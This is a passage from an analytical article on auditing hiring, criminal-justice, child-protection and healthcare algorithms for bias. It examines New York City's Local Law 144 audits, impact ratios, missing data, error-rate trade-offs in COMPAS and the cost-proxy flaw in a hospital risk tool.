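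In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found nine such ratios among 386, but much of the difference comes from counting individual ratios rather than whole audits. A complete audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for combinations of the two), and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. When Gerchick and colleagues counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by combination separately, 23% contained a low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

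Rates for small groups vary a lot by chance, so an auditor who checks enough of them can easily find a ratio below 0.8 for a tool that treats everyone alike. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that 53% of the tools discriminate. The law doesn't require a significance test. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removes some of the noise but also many Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason.

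Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. For two tools from the vendor HackerRank, one of them a plagiarism detector, a high selection rate was bad for applicants. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis.

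### Made-up applicants and other people's applicants

About 75% of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. For the remaining 9%, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the auditor used.

Test data can make an audit worthless. In one case the applicants' scores came from random.uniform, a Python function that picks a random number from a range. Random numbers are unrelated to race or sex, so the groups' rates will be roughly equal whatever the tool does to real people. In another case the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. One vendor's dashboard, based only on test data, marked every result green for "clear".

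Historical data can hide a disparity at one employer, because an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. Nine of them shortlist 30% of both sexes. The tenth uses a different threshold for a different kind of job and shortlists 30% of the men and 15% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.50. In the pooled data, the rates are 30% for men and 28.5% for women, so the ratio is 0.95, and all ten employers can post that figure.

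Gerchick and colleagues report that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found identical results that appeared more than once without explanation, which they call silent duplicates. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from HireVue, a candidate-screening company, seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers could be a legitimate explanation, but an applicant to JetBlue would still learn little about how the tools performed there.

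### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. Auditors leave these people out when they calculate the ratio, and Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much that could change the result.

Take a group with n identified applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose that x more applicants are unidentified. Now assume that all x belong to this group. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

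s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

For example, suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 identified applicants, and 50 applicants are unidentified. The audit reports a selection rate of 40% for the group. If the top group's rate is 50%, the reported ratio is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if all 50 unidentified applicants belong to the group, its real rate could be as low as 26.7% (40/150) if none of them were selected, or as high as 60% (90/150) if all of them were. With the top group's rate unchanged, the real ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.20.

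When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, the lower bound fell below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That figure is a worst case, because the method assumes for each group in turn that every unidentified applicant belongs to it, which can't be true of all the groups at once. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the identified ones, the lower bound fell below 0.8 for 28% of the ratios. In the example, if the group makes up a fifth of identified applicants, it gets 10 of the 50 unidentified ones, and the ratio lies between 0.73 and 0.91.

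The milder figure is more informative, but it may be too mild. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and concluded that people with missing data are unlikely to resemble the rest as closely as that figure assumes. Either way, a reported ratio slightly above 0.8 means little if a third of the applicants are missing from it.

An auditor could often narrow the range without learning anyone's race. The tool's logs should show how many of the unidentified applicants it selected, though the law doesn't require auditors to report this number. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the group's lowest possible selection rate is 40/130, which assumes that all 30 rejected unidentified applicants belong to the group and none of the 20 selected do. The highest is 60/120, which assumes that all 20 selected belong to it and none of the 30 rejected do. The ratio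 then lies between 0.62 and 1.00, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 0.53 to 1.20.

Some auditors were less cautious. One firm said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from this firm in which a tool had failed.

### Why the median misleads

For scoring tools, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one job will interview far fewer than half of them, and the gap between two groups near the top of the scores is usually different from the gap at the median.

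Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups take a test. Both groups' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. This difference is small, because if you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group would have the better score only about 56% of the time.

| Share of all applicants who advance | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
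|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,174 | 8,826 | 0.96 |
| 50% (above the median) | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 2,279 | 1,721 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 602 | 398 | 0.66 |

The published ratio, calculated at the median, would be 0.85, which is above 0.8. But an employer that advanced only the top 5% would have a ratio of 0.66. A slight shift in a bell curve changes the share of people above a cut-off by a much larger proportion when the cut-off is far out in the tail, where there are few people, than when it is near the middle. Real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, so the exact figures will differ, but a ratio calculated at the median should give a very selective employer little assurance.

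An auditor can use the median without knowing any employer's threshold. This is convenient when data is pooled from employers with different thresholds, but it also means that the audit does not measure the decisions those employers made.

### The auditors' own accounts

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. One compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out awful but has to be made before better ones.

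Auditors often had trouble getting data. Vendors usually held it and the law did not require them to cooperate, so auditors had to persuade or pressure them. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also hindered some auditors. Even with full access, an auditor had a lot of freedom to choose which records to use. One told the researchers that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city's guidance barely covered sampling.

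The city's rules prohibit auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said people still did it, often from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because about half the national population is male. Other clients had never collected data on ethnicity or gender and argued that their tools therefore couldn't be biased.

The interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some sold both audits and advice on fixing the tools they audited, while others thought an independent auditor shouldn't give advice at all. In financial auditing, American law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit because they considered it independent enough.

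Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of these practices are. But the interviewees earn their living from such audits, so they have little reason to exaggerate the flaws. Their claims about the benefits deserve more caution, because those claims help to sell audits. One said, plausibly, that the audits had given clients a single document describing their AI system and a way for staff to discuss it.

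### One problem or seventeen?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. She added that it had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

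The State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying, especially since applicants rarely know enough about a hiring process to complain about it.

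The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department has not confirmed these violations. But the Comptroller's staff also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which makes its count hard to trust.

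The choice of companies may matter more than either count. According to Timko and Schmidt, the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore could not have found any employer that had broken the law by publishing nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the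 law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it did.

The department has since gained more money and staff, including a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). The Chief reported in October 2026 that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws (*As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

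It is unclear whether any of this has led to a fine under Local Law 144. To enforce the law against employers that have published nothing, the department would first have to learn how much weight each one gives its software. The Cornell students could not determine this from the employers' websites.

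## How can a disparity escape the test?

An auditor with complete data can calculate every impact ratio correctly and still miss a serious disparity. The ratio compares group averages, so opposite gaps within a group can cancel out, and people outside the data don't affect it. It also counts correct and incorrect selections alike. Conversely, a system that scores everyone accurately can have a ratio below 0.8.

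### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, some for full-time jobs and some for part-time ones.

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 96 of 800 (12%) | 36 of 400 (9%) | 0.75 |
| Part-time | 24 of 200 (12%) | 84 of 600 (14%) | 1.17 |
| All jobs | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 1.00 |

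The overall ratio is 1.00 because women's higher rate in part-time jobs offsets their lower rate in full-time jobs. If the full-time jobs pay better, women are losing out on the more valuable jobs, and an audit of the totals would not show this.

Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison, so the results are less certain. The full-time gap has a z of about 1.6, so it is not statistically significant.

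Splitting can also make a gap disappear. Suppose the same 2,000 people apply, and the employer shortlists 5% of each sex for full-time jobs and 20% of each sex for part-time jobs. Neither type of job has a gap, but overall the employer shortlists 8% of men and 14% of women, a ratio of 0.57. The split probably excuses the employer if men and women freely chose which jobs to apply for, but it hides discrimination if recruiters steered them.

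### Seven stages in Barcelona

Real records can show the same pattern. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. When an employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst chooses search terms, searches the commercial platform TalentClue and picks a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. The audit divides this process into seven stages and covers about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

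Hiring looked equal, since women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists looked less equal when Galdón-Clavell split them by type of job.

| Vacancies | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.032 |
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.010 |
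| €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.829 |

Women did worse in full-time jobs and in better-paid ones. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. In property and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

Nobody aged 55 or over appeared at any stage, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out (TalentClue lets users filter by age and sex), or someone may have removed their records while cleaning the data. An auditor can't calculate a selection rate for a group with no members, so even an audit by age could have skipped them.

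The audit found differences in outcomes but can't establish their causes. The agency keeps no record of analysts' search terms or of the people the platform left out, and TalentClue did not share its matching rules. The data doesn't include qualifications or experience, so some of the gap could reflect differences between candidates. Candidates' preferences could also explain the full-time gap. Galdón-Clavell argues that they can't, because analysts do the matching, but an analyst could be following preferences that candidates stated in their profiles.

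The data has other problems. Gender is missing from 24% of entries, which makes the possible range of each ratio much wider, as it did in New York. The agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions, so the equality in hiring is less certain than the gaps in shortlisting. The significance tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat entries as independent, although one candidate can appear in many of them. Two figures are also inconsistent. The audit reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of non-EU candidates to employers but gives the size of this group as 242, and even one person in 242 is about 0.4%.

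Galdón-Clavell also runs Eticas, an audit firm, and the paper recommends continuous evaluation with support from independent providers. Chance is still unlikely to explain such a wide full-time gap in so large a dataset, but the findings on smaller groups are better treated as leads to investigate.

### Would New York's law have caught it?

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like the ones New York requires would have cleared the system, because men and women had similar hiring outcomes. But audits under Local Law 144 measure how often a tool selects people or gives them high scores, steps that come before hiring. The nearest equivalent in Barcelona is the shortlist.

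In 2017 the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points, and the overall rate was about 18%. If there were roughly equal numbers of men and women, analysts shortlisted about 21% of one sex and 15% of the other, an impact ratio of about 0.69. The published ratio from an audit of that year's shortlists would therefore probably have been well below 0.8. By 2022 the gap had fallen to 1.3 points and the overall rate to about 9%, which gives a ratio of about 0.87 on the same assumption.

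Galdón-Clavell suggests that the gap may have shrunk because more people were competing for each vacancy, which lowered everyone's chances. Halving both rates would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so if competition affected both sexes equally, something else must also have changed, such as the mix of vacancies or the analysts' habits. An annual audit would have recorded the change but not its cause.

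The shortlist only approximates what the law measures, because it reflects both the platform's filtering and the analyst's choices. Nobody could calculate the platform's own selection rate without knowing whom it left out. The law might not apply, since it covers only tools that carry enough weight in the decision. As Galdón-Clavell points out, the law also doesn't require results by salary, working hours or age, so a New York audit in 2022 could have missed most of what this one found.

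### Combinations of groups

A system can also look fair by sex and by race while treating people with a particular combination of the two badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a system that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half of men, half of women, half of Black people and half of white people. Both ratios are 1.00, even though the system rejects every Black woman.

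New York's auditors would catch this case because the city requires them to combine sex with race. But the number of groups grows quickly as auditors add characteristics such as age, disability and religion. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 full combinations, and twenty produce more than a million.

Kearns and colleagues proposed searching for the worst-treated group automatically. The auditor trains a second model on the protected characteristics and the system's decisions to find a group whose results differ from the average. Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to find such a group in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often can. In one experiment, they used simple regression to search a dataset on communities and crime that had 18 protected characteristics.

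The auditor has to decide in advance what counts as a group. Otherwise, anyone could define a group as "all the people this system got wrong" and accuse any imperfect system of being unfair to that group.

To stop tiny groups from dominating the results, Kearns and colleagues multiplied each gap by the group's size:

unfairness = |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| × group's share of the population

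Multiplying each group's gap by its share of applicants can hide serious harm to a minority. A 20-point gap for a group that makes up 2% of applicants scores 0.004, while a one-point gap for a group that makes up half of them scores 0.005. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise the formula for this reason and recommend testing whether each group's gap could be due to chance.

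### Groups too small to test

The method depends on how much data there is. If at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside and outside the group, the auditor uses an ordinary significance test. Otherwise, a computer generates many selection rates that are plausible given the data, and the auditor checks whether nearly all of them show a gap in the same direction. On two standard datasets, a fixed limit of ten percentage points flagged some small groups on weak evidence and missed a significant gap in a large one.

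Even a good test can miss a disparity when the group is small. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before an auditor can show a statistically significant disadvantage. A simple calculation gives the same answer. The probability that the system would reject all of 35 typical applicants is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the cut-off on each side of a two-sided 5% test. So if 34 Black women over 50 applied and the system rejected every one of them, the test would not flag the disparity.

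Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap is real. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates. For rates of 30% and 24%, that is about 850 people per group. For rates of 5% and 4%, it is about 6,700. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but the more selective employer needs about eight times as many applicants.

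Comparing error rates usually takes even more data, because each error rate counts only the people who had a particular outcome. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit tool for clinical risk models, simulates a true five-point gap. The test detected the gap 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group and 73% of the time with 8,000. None of the 78 patient groups in the tool's benchmark had 8,000 members. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

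*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If the plausible range for a gap is 3 to 17 points, the score is 3. If the range includes zero, the score is zero. This should stop developers from sacrificing accuracy to "fix" random noise. But a score of zero could mean that a large group has no gap or that a small group has a severe but uncertain one. It would be more honest for an auditor to call the small group untested, publish its numbers and look for other evidence, such as the filters recruiters used.

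A very large gap can be statistically significant even in a small group. Barcelona's data contained 285 entries for non-binary candidates, and analysts shortlisted 3.51% of them, or about 10. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted about 34. Galdón-Clavell reports that chance is unlikely to explain the gap but cautions that its size is uncertain.

### People missing from the count

A selection rate also depends on who is in the data. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a national system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children to find those who needed protection. Each month the system produced lists for local childhood offices, with alerts for the highest-scoring 5%. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, but *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives an anonymised account.

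The system rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. This would seem to disadvantage citizens if an alert were a burden, but the government wanted alerts to bring support, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard think foreign children were plausibly at higher risk. Many migrant children had no national identity number, so the data probably covered them poorly. Their low scores may therefore reflect missing data rather than low risk, and comparing selection rates can't distinguish the two.

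The rate leaves out children who have no record. Suppose 10,000 foreign children live in a country, but only 4,000 are in its databases. The system flags 200 of those 4,000, or 5%, and it also flags 5% of citizens, all of whom are in the databases. The published ratio would be 1.00. But the system flagged only 2% of all foreign children, so the ratio for the whole population is 0.40.

The developers had also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, yet the system scored them. They had left indigenous status out of the model too, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores than others. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that this omission only made the disparity harder to monitor. Readers can't verify these findings because the system and the country are unnamed.

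Hiring audits can also miss disparities that arise outside the stage they measure. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022) summarises research on earlier discrimination studies, which often measured a single stage, such as who got a callback. They missed what happened in interviews and who saw the job advert. If a platform shows an advert mostly to men, the few women who apply may be selected at the same rate as the men, and the employer's ratio of selection rates will then show no disparity.

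An institution can also improve its figures by adding people to the group being measured. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine prosecutors who start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and courts that release all of them before trial. If a court used to detain 400 of 1,000 Black defendants and the new policy adds another 1,000, the detention rate falls from 40% to 20%. The court still detains 400 people, and 1,000 more now face charges.

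### Equal selection, unequal mistakes

Two groups can have the same selection rate even though the system is much less accurate for one of them. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, 400 in each group would do it well, and the employer shortlists 300 from each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people shortlisted | 260 | 160 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 40 | 140 |
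| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| Capable people rejected (false negative rate) | 35% | 60% |

The impact ratio is 1.00, but a capable person in group B is far more likely to be turned away than a capable person in group A. This could happen if the tool relies on signs of ability that are informative for group A but not for group B.

Eticas found a possible case of this in Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that, in 2,874 records from one hospital, the system flagged 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, a ratio of 0.84. But among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, its prediction was correct for 67.9% of men and 39.3% of women. Among patients who did deteriorate, it also missed a larger share of women in this age group than of the auditors' comparison group.

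A group can be selected for a harmful outcome less often than another group and still receive scores that are too harsh. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, which does not take sex into account. Among people who scored 7 out of 10, less than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. If a court detained everyone who scored 7 or more, it could detain a smaller share of women than of men and still detain some women who were less risky than men it released.

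### Why COMPAS could look both fair and unfair

Comparing error rates as well creates a new problem, because different measures can disagree. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe how ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The table combines ProPublica's figures with the base rates that Chouldechova calculated from the same data. The last figure for white defendants is calculated from the others.

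| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher-risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |
| Labelled higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower-risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Labelled higher-risk overall | 59% | About 35% |

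The vendor pointed to the similar precision, and ProPublica replied that the results looked very different to the people wrongly classified as future criminals. Both sets of figures are correct, and rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows how they are connected:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose COMPAS had a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rates would have to be 42% and 26%. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping precision equal, would raise their false negative rate to about 70%.

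*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that each group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose also that people who reoffend have an average score of y in both groups, and people who don't have an average of x. Then for each group

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

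If y is 0.7 and x is 0.2, the only base rate that satisfies this equation is 40%. Two groups with different base rates therefore can't have the same x and y, unless the predictions are perfect (y = 1 and x = 0).

COMPAS would also have failed the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, because it labelled 41% of Black defendants and about 65% of white defendants lower-risk, a ratio of 0.63. The case still shows that an auditor has to decide which mistakes matter most, and that depends on what the institution does with the score. If a higher-risk label added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would get about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If the label gave someone a place on a support programme, false negatives would be a bigger worry.

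The base rates in the table are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake lowers precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### When accurate scores fail the test

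Accurate scores can produce a low impact ratio if groups differ in their real chances of an outcome. Suppose each applicant for a job has an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of doing it well, and a tool estimates these chances perfectly. The employer shortlists everyone whose chance is above 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an 80% chance | 400 | 300 |
| Applicants with a 50% chance | 300 | 300 |
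| Applicants with a 20% chance | 300 | 400 |
| Base rate | 53% | 47% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 49% |

The ratio is 0.75 and the false negative rates differ, although the employer holds everyone to the same standard and the base rates are only six points apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. The fairness of a threshold depends on how the employer treats people close to it, but selection rates and error rates also reflect how many people are far above or below it.

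They argue that equalising these rates can hurt everyone. In one example using the Broward County data, they assume the best policy is to detain defendants whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25%. Equalising the false positive rates would require thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants who posed little danger and release some Black defendants who posed more. The harm from those releases would often fall on people in the defendants' own communities.

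The argument is persuasive when the scores are accurate, but calibrated scores can still be inaccurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, so it ignores income and credit history and scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still reject reliable Black borrowers because they live in poorer areas. A comparison of selection rates would probably expose this bank, so a low ratio is worth investigating even when the scores are calibrated.

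### When the records are biased

The strongest reply to the argument about differing risk is that the records may misstate the risk. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 18% and 12%. A model that predicted these records perfectly would rate the first group as higher risk, and it would pass a calibration test because the test uses the same records.

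Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point. They note that American police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, especially drug use. Equalising error rates wouldn't fix the problem, because the auditor would calculate those rates from the same biased records. They recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less distorted. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, and Corbett-Davies and Goel take this as a sign of real differences between the groups.

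Each side can be right about some systems, so an auditor who finds a ratio below 0.8 needs evidence about the outcome that doesn't come from the people whose judgement is in question. An employer could give a sample of applicants a practical test and have assessors mark it without knowing their race or sex. Similar evidence about crime is harder to get. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught.

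## What if the system predicts the wrong thing, or predicts badly for everyone?

A system can select every group at the same rate and still be unfit for its purpose. It may predict a poor substitute for what the institution cares about, or predict the right thing badly. Auditors look for both problems by testing validity, which is how well a score measures what people use it to measure, for the people and purpose in question. They check the target variable, how well the score predicts it among the people the institution scores, and whether a prediction of that quality justifies the decision.

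### Asking an oracle

The idea of validity comes from psychology and other social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things they can't observe directly. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) applied it to predictive systems in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They argue that validity comes before fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts.

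They suggest that an agency first imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future. Staff on a child-protection hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then writes down the question it can answer from its records instead, and for which families the two answers are likely to differ. Its records show whether someone reported the family again, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the real risk. The records also show whether the agency removed a child from home, but only for families it investigated.

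A second measure of the outcome can help auditors check whether a system predicts the right thing. The tool used in Allegheny County predicts placement in foster care. Its defenders showed that children with high scores were also more likely to visit an emergency department or stay in hospital because of an injury. This is better evidence than more child-protection records would be, because hospitals record injuries separately from caseworkers' decisions. It is weaker evidence about neglect, which often causes no injury.

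Coston and colleagues also ask the agency to justify each input and describe how the people in the training data differ from the people the system will score. Their list of questions is only an outline, and they acknowledge that practitioners still need to test and refine it.

### Cost as a substitute for illness

The best-known failure of a target variable comes from American healthcare. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had no link to the vendor but had the tool's inputs and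 scores, along with the patients' later medical records and bills.

The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most.

Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the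 same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. They compared a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

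Some later writers misread this figure. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the share would have reached 46.5% if the tool had used a closer measure of need instead of cost. But the swaps relied on illnesses that doctors recorded during the year in question, which would not have been available when the forecast was made. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of a new target separately, by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. So changing the target nearly doubled the share, a large effect but much smaller than the swaps suggest.

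### Which tests would have caught it?

An auditor could have run several standard tests on this tool without finding the problem.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Selection rates | The tool selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often as white patients |
| Calibration against cost | Nearly equal: in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059 |
| Calibration against illness | Unequal: at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions |
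| Calibration against test results | Unequal: at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure |

The selection rates are the most misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the tool selected automatically, so the impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63. The four-fifths rule would therefore have flagged a disadvantage to white patients. The tool selected Black patients more often because they were sicker, but not nearly as often as their illnesses warranted.

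Calibration against cost would also have reassured the auditor. The problem appears only when someone compares the scores with an outcome the vendor did not train the model to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that an audit can certify the wrong objective if it starts after the institution has chosen one. They want auditors to record who chose the target and what alternatives those people considered, as well as why the proxy represents the real goal. That record would have drawn attention to the use of cost, but an auditor would still have needed medical records to show that the choice did harm.

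The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that used the same inputs and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients in the vendor's data had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%. The vendor had not yet released the change when the paper came out.

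### Equally bad for everyone

The healthcare tool hurt one group more than another, so a better comparison between groups could reveal the problem, but comparing groups doesn't help when a system performs equally badly for all of them.

Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 people, and 2% of them commit fraud. Its model flags 60% of the people who commit fraud and 10% of those who don't.

| | Committing fraud | Innocent | Total |
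|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,820 | 8,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,100 people the model flags, 980 (89%) are innocent. If the same percentages hold in every group, all the impact ratios are 1.0, and error rates and precision are equal across groups.

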